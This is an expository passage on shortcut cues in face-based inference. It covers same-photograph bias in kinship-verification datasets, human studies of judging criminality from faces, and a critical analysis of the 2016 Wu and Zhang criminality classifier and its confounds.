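Dawson and colleagues recommend that anyone building a kinship dataset run a same-photograph detector on it. The builder can then remove the cue, or balance it so that shared photographs are as common among unrelated pairs as among related ones. They also warn against making the unrelated pairs too easy, for example by pairing people of different ancestry or choosing a child who is older than the parents.

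A small extension of the formula shows why balancing works. If a share *q*′ of the unrelated pairs also come from one photograph, the detector's accuracy as a kinship classifier is

[1 + (*q* − *q*′)(*h* − *f*)] / 2.

When *q*′ equals *q*, this is 50 per cent however good the detector is. A builder could therefore leave relatives from shared photographs in the dataset, provided that it also included enough strangers from shared photographs.

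Removal is harder if most of the related pairs share a photograph. Suppose someone used this detector, at its equal error rate, to clean 1,000 related pairs, 935 of them from shared photographs. It would miss about 65 of those 935 and keep about 60 of the 65 pairs from separate photographs. About 125 pairs would remain, and more than half of them would still share a photograph. If 200 of the 1,000 pairs shared a photograph, about 758 would remain and fewer than 2 per cent of them would share one. A stricter threshold would catch more shared photographs, but it would also discard more pairs from separate photographs. If the detector responds to resemblance, those discarded pairs would tend to be the relatives who look most alike.

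Some researchers take a stricter view than Dawson and colleagues. The survey *Modeling of Facial Aging and Kinship* (2018) says that datasets with faces cropped from the same photograph are biased and cannot be used for kinship verification.

Peng and colleagues took the opposite position when they merged six datasets into one. They acknowledged that KinFaceW is easy to classify but kept it, partly because they expect practical uses to involve faces cropped from the same photograph. As in the wedding-party example, a dataset for that use would also need pairs of strangers cropped from the same photograph. Their stronger argument is that the KinFaceW pairs make up only 0.62 per cent of the merged dataset, too few to affect overall accuracy much.

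## What kinship classifiers can do once the shared photograph is removed

By 1984 psychologists were testing whether people can tell from photographs which strangers are related, and their photographs had some of the same problems. *Third Party Kinship Recognition* (Fasolt, 2021) reviewed 23 studies and found that some researchers had asked families to send in snapshots, which a judge can sometimes match by background or lighting alone.

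Fasolt also describes a 1999 study in which Parr and de Waal reported that chimpanzees could match portraits of unfamiliar mothers and sons, but not of mothers and daughters. Researchers looked for evolutionary reasons for the difference. In 2004 Vokey showed the original portraits to people, who also did better with sons. When Vokey cropped the portraits tightly or rebalanced the wrong answer choices, people could still match relatives by resemblance, but the advantage for sons disappeared. That advantage seems to have come from the way the portraits were framed.

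### People judging standardised photographs

For a cleaner test, Fasolt and colleagues photographed children at a science centre from a fixed distance of 90 centimetres, using six cameras and two flash units. A program selected 50 pairs of full siblings aged 3 to 17 and matched each pair with two unrelated children of the same sexes and ethnicity, whose ages were within a year of the siblings' ages. All the children were white, and none appeared in more than one pair.

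The cameras produced three-dimensional images, so the researchers could separate the shape of a face from its colouring. One group of 65 people judged the full images, another saw only the shapes, and a third saw each child's skin and eyes on a head of average shape. The figures are percentages, and guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Version | Siblings judged related | Unrelated pairs judged related | Accuracy |
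|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 61.7 | 36.2 | 62.8 |
| Shape only | 61.7 | 42.4 | 59.7 |
| Colouring only | 57.2 | 38.6 | 59.3 |

The shape-only result is the hardest to attribute to an artefact, because people did better than chance with no lighting or skin tone to compare. Siblings visited the centre together, so the researchers probably photographed them within minutes of each other, and a slight drift in the flash or cameras could have affected their pictures in the same way.

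Fasolt also measured sensitivity, *d*′, which is zero for someone who guesses and rises as the two kinds of pair become easier to tell apart. It was 0.49 for shape and 0.47 for colouring. If the two supply independent information, someone who uses both should reach

√(0.49² + 0.47²) = 0.68,

and the judges of the full images reached 0.65. Colouring therefore seems to carry some information about kinship that shape doesn't, even among white children. Not all of it need be inherited, because brothers and sisters often share a diet and spend similar amounts of time in the sun.

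In *Kin recognition and perceived facial similarity* (Hansen, DeBruine and colleagues, 2020), 143 people judged whether pairs of children were related. The odds that they answered "related" were about three times as high for siblings as for unrelated pairs, which corresponds to roughly 63 per cent accuracy if both kinds of mistake are equally common. The children match those in Fasolt's experiment in number and age, so a second group of judges probably saw the same faces. However, Hansen and colleagues also describe earlier studies in which people detected sibling pairs among different children and among adults.

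People are evidently only slightly better than chance at judging kinship from faces. *Facial Kinship Verification* describes a study by Bordallo Lopez and colleagues in which people tended to do better with siblings than with parents and children.

Comparisons between people and machines are harder to interpret, because most use the public datasets, where a machine could win by being better at exploiting shared photographs. Robinson's doctoral dissertation, *Automatic Face Understanding* (2021), reports that people averaged about four points less than the program on part of Cornell KinFace, with individual scores ranging from 50 to 90 per cent. The 2020 survey by Robinson and colleagues describes a larger study, with more than 300 people recruited online, in which the machine also did better.

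People can take shortcuts too. *Facial Kinship Verification* notes that participants in most of these experiments could use ethnicity, age differences or their knowledge of celebrities. In *Augmenting automated kinship verification*, 325 online workers made more than 50,000 judgements about pairs from three datasets. They did better with faces of their own race and with pairs of the same gender.

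### Families in the Wild

Robinson and colleagues released Families in the Wild in 2016, partly because earlier datasets were too small to train deep networks. They gathered family photographs from the web covering 11 relationships, including siblings and grandparents. Since 2017 they have run public challenges on the dataset, one of which attracted more than 500 teams on the competition site Kaggle.

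The fifth challenge split the dataset by family, so that nobody in the test set had a relative in the training set. The copy used for *Solving the Families In the Wild Kinship Verification Challenge by Program Synthesis* (Huang, Strome and colleagues, 2021) had 571 families for training, 192 for validation and 190 for testing. Half the test pairs were relatives.

In December 2019 a participant pointed out that the dataset's training list often labelled the same two people as both brothers and sisters (stefhoer, 2019, *Training/Validation label inconsistencies*). Removing the wrong labels cut the list from 264,000 pairs to 205,000. An organiser confirmed the problem and corrected the labels three days later. The people affected were all siblings, so the errors did not label unrelated people as relatives, but they would have distorted separate results for brothers and sisters.

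*The 5th Recognizing Families in the Wild Data Challenge* (Robinson, Qin and colleagues, 2021) still gives 264,540 training pairs. Either the organisers reprinted an old table or the duplicates stayed in the list.

### Scores from 2018 to 2023

The organisers' baseline was a network that a different team had trained to recognise individuals, with no training on kinship. It labelled two people as relatives if their faces were similar enough, and it was 64 per cent accurate. In 2018, the best published method in Dawson and colleagues' list scored 74.9 per cent. The leading entries reached 78 per cent in 2020 and 80 per cent in 2021.

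The 2021 winner, TeamCNU, also began with a face-recognition network, but went on to train it with pairs of relatives. If *s* measures how similar the network's measurements of two faces are, then for a person *x* and a relative *y* the training procedure reduces

−log [*e*^(*s*(*x*, *y*)/*τ*) / Σ *e*^(*s*(*x*, *z*)/*τ*)],

where *z* runs over the other faces in the same batch, including *y*, and *τ* is a small constant. This pushes relatives together and strangers apart. In their own version of the method, Peng and colleagues set *τ* to 0.08, so a stranger whose similarity to *x* is 0.1 higher than another's counts about 3.5 times as much. Most of the effort therefore goes into separating *x* from the strangers who look most like *x*. If those strangers mostly differ from *x* in ancestry or age, the network can still use these differences to reduce the total.

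Two conditions in 2021 made the task easier than it would be in a real application. The organisers had already released the test labels and relied on a rule against studying them. Huang and colleagues, whose entries scored 77 per cent, knew that half the test pairs were relatives, so they set their threshold to classify about half the pairs as related. They wrote that this helped slightly.

Later papers often report only the four parent–child relationships. The table shows accuracies in per cent that Peng and colleagues compiled. It includes FaCoRNet, the method from *Kinship Representation Learning with Face Componential Relation* (2023), and two versions of KFC, Peng and colleagues' own system.

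| Method | Father–daughter | Mother–daughter | Father–son | Mother–son | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vuvko, 2020 | 75.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| TeamCNU, 2021 | 75.0 | 80.0 | 82.0 | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| FaCoRNet, 2023 | 79.5 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 80.2 | 81.6 |
| KFC, trained to predict race, 2023 | 79.1 | 83.6 | 84.6 | 78.3 | 81.4 |
| KFC, trained to discard race, 2023 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 81.7 | 77.4 | 80.1 |

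FaCoRNet averaged 79.8 per cent when built on an older face recognition network, so 1.8 points of the improvement come from the newer one.

### Cues that remain

Peng and colleagues' experiments give the best indication of how much ancestry contributes to accuracy. On their merged dataset, training the network to predict race as well as kinship raised accuracy from 81.7 to 85.8 per cent. If they formed the unrelated pairs by random shuffling, about 40 per cent of those pairs would contain people of different races, and a program that compared only race would be about 70 per cent accurate.

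The effect is smaller on Families in the Wild, where the version trained to discard race was 1.3 points less accurate. That version may have kept some racial information, since this kind of training rarely removes all of it.

Taking relatives from separate photographs doesn't solve the problem by itself. KFC scored 84.1 per cent on UB KinFace, which does this. But about half the families in UB KinFace are Asian and nearly half are Caucasian, so the program that compares only race would score about 77 per cent if the unrelated pairs were made by random shuffling.

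For Families in the Wild, a rough calculation shows how much of the 80 per cent could come from shortcuts. Random shuffling would make about 31 per cent of the unrelated test pairs mixed. Suppose a classifier gets all of these right, and also gets right the 20 per cent of related pairs that might share a photograph, going by the detector's score of 58.6 per cent. If it is right about a share *a* of all the other pairs, then

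½[0.20 + 0.80*a* + 0.31 + 0.69*a*] = 0.80,

which makes *a* about 0.73. So even a classifier that fully exploited both shortcuts would have to be right about nearly three quarters of the pairs in which neither helps. Family resemblance is the most likely explanation, especially since people can detect it in matched photographs. Some of the 73 per cent may still come from age, or from differences in ancestry within the four broad racial groups.

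Errors on real families also suggest that ancestry affects the classifiers' answers. Robinson and colleagues show a family with three daughters whose parents are of different races. The baseline classified each daughter as related to her mother but not to her father. A program that relies on ancestry would often make this mistake, although the daughters may just look more like their mother.

The effect of age is harder to assess. A classifier can reject a shuffled pair with an implausible age gap without measuring resemblance. Hansen and colleagues found that human judges also said "related" less often when two children were further apart in age, whether or not they were siblings. Matching unrelated pairs for age, as the Glasgow researchers did, would remove this cue from a kinship dataset.

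Splitting the data by family prevents a classifier from memorising the test families during kinship training, but its recognition network may already have been trained on photographs of them. TeamCNU's network was first trained on MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity photographs, and families with many pictures on the web often include someone famous. This overlap is probably a minor problem for such networks, because training them to tell a father from his son doesn't train them to detect that the two are related.

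### Missing children

Peng and colleagues expected practical uses to involve crops from one photograph. Their argument fits photo albums better than finding missing children, which is the first use they mention. The parents' pictures and the picture of a child found years later would come from different places and cameras, so a classifier that depended on shared lighting would tend to reject the true parents.

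The challenge includes a search task modelled on missing-person cases. A program receives pictures of one person and ranks 31,787 face images by how likely each is to show a relative. In 2021 the best entry placed at least one relative in its top five in 60 per cent of searches, compared with 45 per cent for the baseline.

A real search for a missing child would be harder than this task. Every person in the task had at least one relative among the images, and some had more than 20, whereas a missing child may not be in the database. A few of the relatives' images may also have come from the same photograph as the search picture.

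Classifiers do better when they compare a child with both parents, and the best entry for that task was 84 per cent accurate. Suppose a database holds 10,000 children, one of whom is the couple's, and the program is wrong 16 per cent of the time for related and unrelated children alike. It would have an 84 per cent chance of flagging the right child but would also flag about 1,600 unrelated ones, so it could shorten a search but could not identify anyone.

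### What researchers have changed since 2018

Robinson and colleagues accepted the criticism that the older datasets mostly used faces from the same photographs, and cited both the colour baseline and the same-photograph detector. They did not report running such a detector on Families in the Wild, although Dawson and colleagues had recommended it.

KinFaceW scores still circulate, despite the 2016 recommendation to stop using the datasets. HyperAI's public leaderboard, *Kinship Verification On Kinfacew Ii*, ranks a method with 93.0 per cent accuracy first without mentioning shared photographs, which alone could account for that score.

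*CI3Former* (2025) presents a network that combines information from the two images before its final prediction, and reports that it outperforms earlier methods on four kinship datasets. Higher scores on several datasets are weak evidence of progress if the same shortcut works on all of them.

Some researchers now test whether a classifier still works on a dataset it wasn't trained on. *A New Transformer-Based Approach for Audio-Based Kinship Verification* (2026) does this for classifiers that judge kinship from recorded speech, and introduces a Mandarin dataset labeled for age and gender as well as kinship.

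Multimodal models, which accept images or sound as well as text, could also be tested on kinship, but benchmarks have concentrated on other abilities. *FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) tested 28 models on 5,000 questions about faces. Its six categories cover topics such as recognition, authentication and bias, but not kinship.

*FriendBench* (2026) tests whether 26 models can tell if two people in a recorded conversation already know each other. All the recordings come from one dataset, and every pair answers the same type of ice-breaker question, so neither the source nor the type of question should reveal the answer. On 96 pairs, the best model was about as accurate as a crowd of human judges. The strongest models leaned towards answering "stranger", while people's answers were more balanced. Adding video to the audio helped people but not the strongest models.

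The same controls would work for a kinship test, but the families would have to be unknown to the public. A multimodal model that recognises an actor may have learned from text who the actor's parents are, and could then answer correctly without comparing the faces.

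## People asked to pick out criminals from photographs

Relatives resemble each other, so people can still match them when researchers standardise the photographs. The evidence that criminals also share a look is much weaker. The idea grew out of physiognomy, the practice of reading character from faces, which dates back to ancient Greece. Johann Caspar Lavater, a Zurich clergyman, made physiognomy popular in the eighteenth century. In an essay for Chicago Booth, the psychologist Alexander Todorov recounts that Charles Darwin almost missed his voyage on the *Beagle* because the captain, an admirer of Lavater, thought a man with Darwin's nose would lack determination.

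Cesare Lombroso, an Italian professor, applied physiognomy to crime in *Criminal Man* (1876). He believed that some people are born criminals, with inherited flaws that show in their anatomy and behaviour. Boing Boing (2010) describes the book as a statistical comparison of convicts with soldiers. According to Bowyer and colleagues, later critics discredited the work because its control groups weren't valid. Armies select for age and fitness, for example, so soldiers may look different from convicts for reasons unrelated to crime.

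### Arrest photographs and campus photographs

*The Accuracy of Inferences about Criminality Based on Facial Appearance* (Valla, Ceci and Williams, Cornell University, 2011) reports two experiments. In one, raters viewed headshots of 32 men. Sixteen had convictions for arson, assault, drug dealing or rape, and the other 16 were students. The raters knew that some of the men were convicts, and estimated how likely each was to be a criminal.

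Valla and colleagues reported that people could reliably tell the groups apart, even after controls for race, age, attractiveness, emotional expression and clues to where the pictures came from. The raters could not tell which crime a man had committed. Sučić, Wertag and colleagues, in *Who's That girl?*, give the sensitivity (*d*′) as 0.5, which corresponds to about 60 per cent accuracy for someone who favours neither answer. Fasolt's participants did about as well at recognising siblings from the shape of the face alone.

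Todorov, Olivola and colleagues (2015) pointed out that the criminals appeared in mug shots and the other men in photographs taken on a campus. The raters may therefore have been responding to the kind of photograph. Cropping out the background doesn't remove the expression of a man the police have just arrested.

Members of an online forum tried the test in the thread *Can you tell criminals from non-criminals by sight?*. One of them wrote that, in the original study, people who suspected that some pictures were mug shots did no better than the others. If so, this supports the study only slightly, because a rater can respond to fear or defiance in a face without knowing what caused it. Another member noticed after a few rows of faces that they had begun to look for the "mugshot look".

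Showing the same people in both kinds of photograph tests the problem directly. *Accuracy and Consensus in Judgments of Trustworthiness From Faces* (Rule, Krendl and colleagues, 2013) did this with 38 minor celebrities who had arrest records. One group of students rated the trustworthiness of the celebrities in their mug shots, mixed with pictures of 38 Nobel Peace Prize winners. A second group rated press photographs of the same celebrities, mixed with the same pictures of the prize winners. All the men were white, and the researchers converted every picture to greyscale and cropped it to the head. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

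| Photographs of the celebrities | Celebrities | Nobel laureates |
|---|---|---|
| Mug shots | 3.13 | 4.23 |
| Press photographs | 4.02 | 3.96 |

The laureates looked far more trustworthy than the celebrities in the first group and no more trustworthy in the second. The laureates were rated 0.27 points higher when their pictures appeared among mug shots, which accounts for about a quarter of the 1.10-point gap. Rule and colleagues think the photographs may explain why an earlier study found a difference in trustworthiness between the laureates and America's Most Wanted.

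Even ordinary photographs of one person can give very different impressions. Todorov and Porter took several pictures of each person from a face-recognition database and asked people to rate each picture on seven traits. Ratings varied at least as much, or nearly as much, between pictures of the same person as between different people. A researcher who chooses one picture per person, or lets the people pictured choose their own, can therefore create or remove a difference in ratings between two groups.

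Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* describes a study that shows the effect in guesses about wealth. People were right about 57 per cent of the time with dating-site photographs, but 51.5 per cent of the time with photographs taken under standardised conditions. Since chance would give 50 per cent, standardising the photographs removed nearly four fifths of the apparent ability.

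### Attempts to use comparable photographs

Sučić and colleagues took ID-style photographs, rather than mug shots, of ten women from Interpol's list of wanted suspects and compared them with photographs of ten of their own friends and acquaintances. The 832 online participants correctly labelled 70 per cent of the friends and 45 per cent of the suspects, or 57 per cent overall.

This result is weaker than it looks from the number of participants, because everyone saw the same 20 faces. The average score was 11.45 out of 20, and guessing would give 10. If nearly everyone recognised one of the friends as innocent, that face alone would raise the average by almost half a point, so three such faces could account for the whole effect. The photographs also still came from two sources, and the women on Interpol's list were suspects who may not have been convicted.

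Royer's *Convictable Faces* (2018), another Cornell study, took both groups of photographs from the same source. Bowyer and colleagues report that people's accuracy was low but above chance. Royer concluded that things other than the face probably had an important influence on people's decisions. Royer also warned against using the results in criminal justice, except to understand how people see faces in a social setting. Using a common source removes the most obvious confound, but the two groups of pictures may still differ in clothing, background or other things unrelated to the face.

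Rule and colleagues also used comparable pictures in two of their other experiments. One matched 15 executives convicted of fraud with 15 executives of equal rank in the same industries, using professional portraits taken before any arrest or indictment. The average trustworthiness ratings were 3.85 for the convicted men and 3.97 for the others. The other experiment compared 25 soldiers convicted of war crimes with 25 who had received the Purple Heart, and the averages were 4.01 and 4.12. Both convicted groups were rated less trustworthy, as expected, but neither difference is statistically significant, and samples this small could easily miss a slight effect.

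Lin and colleagues had a more positive result with politicians, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Can Infer Which Politicians Are Corrupt From Their Faces*. They collected smiling black-and-white portraits of 72 white male officials, half of them convicted of corruption. People could tell the two groups apart at better than chance. Lin cautioned that some of the "clean" politicians might have avoided being caught, and that looking corruptible could itself count against a defendant. The result may therefore reflect who gets convicted more than who is corrupt.

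### Agreement, conviction and crime

People may agree about who looks criminal and still be wrong. *An Investigation of Criminal Face Bias in the Innocence Project Cases* (Clevinger, 2020) describes a 1933 experiment in which people tried to match magazine photographs with occupations. They did little better than chance but often chose the same wrong person. Later work, much of it by Todorov, found that people form such impressions within about a tenth of a second. Todorov's group also built mathematical models that can make a face look more or less trustworthy, but these models predict people's impressions of a face rather than the person's character.

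The word "agreement" can suggest more than the data show. In Rule and colleagues' study of executives, the correlation between two people's ratings averaged only about 0.10. Averaging over many raters cancels out much of their individual taste. If *r* is the average correlation between two raters and *k* is the number of raters, the reliability of their combined rating is

*kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

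With 50 raters and an *r* of 0.10, the reliability of the average rating is about 0.85. A second group of 50 would therefore give the faces similar average scores, although any two raters might disagree about most of the faces. The averages were reliable but didn't distinguish the convicted executives from the others.

Correctly guessing who was convicted is also different from correctly guessing who committed a crime, because a person's looks can affect whether they are convicted. Clevinger describes an experiment by Flowe and Humphries, *An Examination of Criminal Face Bias in a Random Sample of Police Lineups* (2011), in which people who hadn't seen the crime tried to pick the suspect out of real police line-ups. When they had no description of the culprit, they tended to choose whoever looked most criminal. The police suspects also looked more criminal than the other people in the line-ups,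 so an innocent suspect would have been at a disadvantage.

Experiments with mock trials show a similar bias. In a study reported by SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Jaeger and colleagues used software to make the same defendants look more or less trustworthy, which affected the verdicts. Courthouse News describes a Cornell experiment in which mock jurors read the same case with different photographs. Jurors who relied on logic and those who relied on emotion convicted attractive defendants at similar rates, but the emotional group was 22 per cent more likely to convict unattractive ones.

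An invented example shows how such a bias could look like an ability to recognise criminals. Suppose the police arrest 1,000 stern-looking people and 1,000 mild-looking ones, and half of each group are guilty. The courts usually convict the guilty, but they are harsher on stern-looking people.

| Suspects | Guilty and convicted | Innocent and convicted | All convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 stern-looking | 450 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 600 |
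| 1,000 mild-looking | 350 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 400 |

A rater who calls every stern face "criminal" and every mild one "non-criminal" matches the court's verdict for 600 people in each group, or 60 per cent of the total. But the same answers are right about who committed the crime only 50 per cent of the time. If *c*ₛ and *c*ₘ are the conviction rates for stern and mild faces, the rater's accuracy about convictions is

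½ + (*c*ₛ − *c*ₘ) / 2,

which is above 50 per cent whenever the courts convict stern-looking people more often, even if looks and guilt are unrelated.

This probably isn't the main explanation for the 2011 result, though. Valla and colleagues compared convicts with students, not with acquitted suspects. If half of the students looked stern, 70 per cent of the convicts would have to look stern for the rater to reach 60 per cent accuracy. Stern-looking people would then have to be about 2.3 times as likely to end up convicted. Smaller biases in police suspicion, line-ups and verdicts could multiply to that much, but the difference between mug shots and campus photographs is a simpler explanation.

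The best evidence that looks matter in real cases comes from sentencing. In *Facial Trustworthiness Predicts Extreme Criminal-Sentencing Outcomes* (2015), Wilson and Rule studied 742 convicted murderers in Florida. Those whose faces people rated as less trustworthy were more likely to have been sentenced to death than to life in prison. To check whether the men who looked less trustworthy had committed worse murders, the researchers repeated the study with men whose murder convictions were later overturned. KVPR (2015), a public radio station, reports that they used 37 photographs from the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. The result was the same, although these men's faces could hardly have reflected murders they didn't commit. Both studies compare sentences among people who had been convicted, so they don't show that looks affect who is convicted.

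To test whether people can tell from a photograph who committed an act, researchers need to know who did it without relying on a court. Rule and colleagues did this by observing cheating directly. They photographed 46 students under identical conditions, then gave them a five-minute test with a $100 prize for the best score and watched through a one-way mirror. Twenty-six students cheated by working after the bell. Other people's ratings of how trustworthy the students looked were unrelated to who cheated (a correlation of 0.06). The same raters judged extraversion somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.30 between their ratings and the students' descriptions of themselves, so the photographs did carry some information about personality. Working past the bell is much less serious than arson or assault, however, so the result may not apply to such crimes.

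Some later evidence is more favourable to face reading. *Face-Based Judgments*, a study of 1,386 American and Korean adults, found in its first experiment that people's judgements of faces could accurately predict behaviour. Such a link need not be inborn. Todorov and colleagues suggest that people who look threatening may meet more hostility and become more aggressive in response. Impressions of them would then be partly accurate, but only because others had already treated them as threatening.

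Computer programs that learn from convictions also have these problems. A program trained on police or court labels could learn which faces attract suspicion. This could also be true of the 2016 criminality classifier, whose makers cited the experiment by Valla and colleagues when they replied to their critics.

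## Identity photographs of convicts and professionals: the 2016 criminality classifier

In November 2016 two engineering researchers, Wu and Zhang, posted *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images* (2016), which reported that a computer could tell criminals from other people by their faces. They trained four programs on identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men, and the best program was 89.5 per cent accurate. The press covered the paper within days. An early article in The Intercept, *Troubling Study Says Artificial Intelligence Can Predict Who Will Be Criminals* (2016), connected the work with phrenology and other long-rejected forms of physiognomy.

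Wu and Zhang reasoned that being a criminal takes unusual personal traits, so if faces reflect character at all, criminals should be among the easiest people to pick out. Low accuracy would therefore have been strong evidence against physiognomy, but high accuracy supports it only if the photographs of criminals and non-criminals don't differ in any other way.

The classifier's labels came from the police and the courts, so they depended on human judgment. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang nevertheless thought a computer would judge more fairly than a person because it has no emotions or prejudices and is not affected by poor sleep.

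Wu and Zhang strengthened their claim when they revised the paper. In the first version, they wrote that their classifiers "produce evidence for the validity" of inferring criminality from faces. In the abstract of a revised version, they wrote that the classifiers "empirically establish the validity" of doing so. They also added new controls and a remark that they had initially expected machine learning to refute physiognomy.

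### Police photographs and web photographs

All the men were between 18 and 55, with no facial hair, scars or other markings. Wu and Zhang used a program to collect 1,126 "non-criminal" photographs from the web. The men in them included waiters, construction workers, drivers, estate agents, doctors, lawyers and professors, and about half had university degrees.

National and provincial police departments had published 330 of the 730 "criminal" photographs as pictures of wanted suspects, and one city's police department supplied the other 400 under a confidentiality agreement. Wu and Zhang stressed that the pictures were normal identity photographs and not mugshots.

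They say that 235 of the men in this group committed violent crimes and the "remaining 536" committed non-violent ones, which makes 771 men instead of 730. This miscount does not affect the classifier's accuracy. They also describe the whole group as convicted, but police usually publish wanted notices for people they have yet to catch or bring to trial, so up to 45 per cent of the men labelled "criminal" may not have been convicted.

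The larger problem is that every "criminal" photograph came from the police and every "non-criminal" one from the web. Bowyer and colleagues pointed out that any difference between the two kinds of photograph therefore matches the labels perfectly.

The men may also have differed in ways unrelated to crime. One city's police supplied 55 per cent of the "criminals", while the web photographs could have come from anywhere in the country. Wu and Zhang wrote that the men lived in many regions, from the north-east to the far south, but did not say whether the two groups had the same regional mix. They gave one age range for everyone but no average age for either group. A classifier could gain a little accuracy from regional differences in appearance or from signs of age, both of which are real features of the face.

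To make the images comparable, Wu and Zhang cut out the face and upper neck, removed the background, and aligned each face in a greyscale image of 80 by 80 pixels. They then gave every image the same overall distribution of light and dark tones. In the revised version they also describe a step to remove traces of JPEG compression. This processing removed most differences in colour and exposure but left the expression, head tilt and any skin retouching.

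### Accuracy of the four classifiers

Three of the programs used standard methods. Logistic regression adds up weighted measurements and compares the total with a threshold. The *k*-nearest-neighbours method gives a face the most common label among the training faces closest to it. A support vector machine finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. Wu and Zhang ran each on four kinds of input: the positions of landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, two other sets of measurements, and all three sets combined. The fourth program, a neural network, worked directly from the pixels.

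They used ten-fold cross-validation, so in each round each program was trained on about 1,670 photographs and tested on the remaining 186 or so. They repeated the procedure ten times with different random splits.

The neural network performed best, with an accuracy of 89.51 per cent and an AUC of 0.954. The support vector machine reached 88.98 per cent accuracy with the combined measurements and had an AUC of 0.930. Nearest neighbours had an AUC of 0.884, and logistic regression had an AUC of 0.867. For comparison, a program that always answered "non-criminal" would be right 60.7 per cent of the time.

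The classifier's accuracy is the share of all photographs, of criminals and "non-criminals" together, that it labelled correctly. Readers often mistook it for the share of criminals that the program caught. Biometric Update's *Shanghai researchers create AI system detecting criminals from face features*, for example, reported that the network "correctly identified the criminal in 89.5 percent of cases". The network was probably better at recognising "non-criminals" than criminals.

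### Random labels

Wu and Zhang tried to show that their result was not due to chance. In one control they randomly labelled the 1,856 photographs, then trained and tested the programs again. Average accuracy fell to 48 per cent, about what guessing would produce. They got similar results when they randomly split only the "criminals", or only the "non-criminals", into two classes. They also tried three new sets of 1,500 photographs, one of Chinese women, one of Caucasian men and one of Caucasian women. With random labels, no program recognised more than 53 per cent of the faces in the class it was supposed to detect.

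Training on random labels is a good test for overfitting. If the programs could score well on held-out photographs by memorising chance features of the training photographs, they should have scored well with random labels too. The test would also have exposed some mistakes in the procedure, such as letting a program see the test labels.

Wu and Zhang also wrote that the jump in performance with the true labels "can only be explained by intrinsic separability" of the two groups. But a test with random labels can't distinguish a difference between faces from a difference between photographs. In the example of the black and white hats, random relabelling would mix the colours in both classes, so a classifier that responds only to hats would drop to 50 per cent and pass the test without using the face.

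Wu and Zhang could have run a more informative check by training a program to separate the 330 pictures of wanted suspects from the 400 pictures supplied by the city police. Both sets have the label "criminal", so high accuracy would have suggested that the programs could recognise where a picture came from. Wu and Zhang reported only random divisions of the criminal photographs.

### Noise and landmarks

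Wu and Zhang knew that different cameras could leave faint traces in the pixels. To mask these, they added random noise to every photograph and repeated the experiments. The strength of the noise is *σ*, and the noise was visible at *σ* = 0.03. They also tested programs that received only the positions of facial landmarks, which they considered independent of the camera. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

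| Program and input | No noise | *σ* = 0.01 | *σ* = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, pixels | 89.5 | 82.7 | 76.9 |
| Support vector machine, combined measurements | 89.0 | 81.0 | 73.1 |
| Support vector machine, landmarks | 83.0 | 81.5 | 79.3 |
| Logistic regression, landmarks | 83.7 | 80.2 | 77.5 |
| Nearest neighbours, landmarks | 79.2 | 78.0 | 76.8 |

These results are good evidence that camera noise does not explain most of the accuracy. The heavier noise would drown out a camera's faint pixel pattern, and that pattern has almost no effect on the measured position of landmarks such as the corner of the mouth. Distance from the camera could still affect the landmarks somewhat, because a close-up makes the nose look larger relative to the rest of the face.

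The network lost 12.6 points under the heavier noise, while the support vector machine that used landmarks lost 3.7 and ended up ahead of it. The network's original advantage therefore seems to have come from fine detail, which could be skin texture but could also be retouching, sharpness or traces of resizing.

Wu and Zhang showed that landmarks alone gave about 83 per cent accuracy. Landmarks mostly record the arrangement of the features, which depends on anatomy but also on expression and pose, and they are the measurements in which a smile would show most directly. The result therefore makes the camera a less likely explanation but does not make expression any less likely.

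In a last control they photographed ten male Chinese students casually, four times each in different surroundings, and gave the pictures to the trained programs. The results were consistent with a probability above 83 per cent. If this means that two pictures of one student usually got the same label, it is weaker than it sounds. A program that flagged 7 per cent of pictures at random, regardless of who was in them, would give two pictures the same label with probability

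0.93² + 0.07² = 0.87.

Consistency is informative only if one also knows how many pictures the programs flagged.

### Three measurements around the mouth and eyes

Wu and Zhang used a method that selects the most useful regions of an image to find out which parts of the face mattered. It led them to three measurements: the curvature of the upper lip, the distance between the inner corners of the eyes, and the angle between lines drawn from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth.

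They rescaled each measurement to run from 0 to 1 and compared the two groups. They also calculated the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If *P*ᵢ and *Q*ᵢ are the shares of "criminals" and "non-criminals" in the *i*th bar of a histogram, the distance is

*H* = √(1 − Σ √(*P*ᵢ*Q*ᵢ)).

The standardised difference in the table is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread within a group, which is calculated from the variances Wu and Zhang report.

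| Measurement | "Criminals", mean | "Non-criminals", mean | Standardised difference | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-lip curvature | 0.581 | 0.486 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Distance between inner eye corners | 0.389 | 0.412 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Nose–mouth angle | 0.296 | 0.386 | 0.72 | 0.39 |

By these averages, the nose–mouth angle was 23.4 per cent smaller for "criminals" and the lip curvature 19.6 per cent larger. Wu and Zhang swapped the two percentages in the text of both versions of their paper. Each percentage depends on where the rescaled measurement has its zero, so neither describes the face itself. If the angles in the collection ran from 60 to 100 degrees, for example, the averages would be 71.8 degrees for the "criminals" and 75.4 for the "non-criminals", a difference of about 5 per cent.

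### The smile explanation

In the Calling Bullshit case study *Criminal machine learning*, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who teach a university course on misleading uses of data, pointed out that both mouth measurements change when a person smiles. The corners of the mouth spread apart, which widens the angle, and the upper lip straightens, which reduces its curvature. The "non-criminals" differed from the "criminals" in both of these ways.

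A rough calculation shows how little smiling this would take. If the mouth is *w* wide and the tip of the nose is *h* above the line between its corners, the angle is

*θ* = 2 arctan(*w* / 2*h*).

A mouth 50 millimetres wide and 35 millimetres below the nose gives an angle of 71.1 degrees. A faint smile that widens the mouth by 3 millimetres and lifts its corners by 1 millimetre increases the angle to 75.9 degrees. This change is slightly larger than the gap between the groups in the invented example above.

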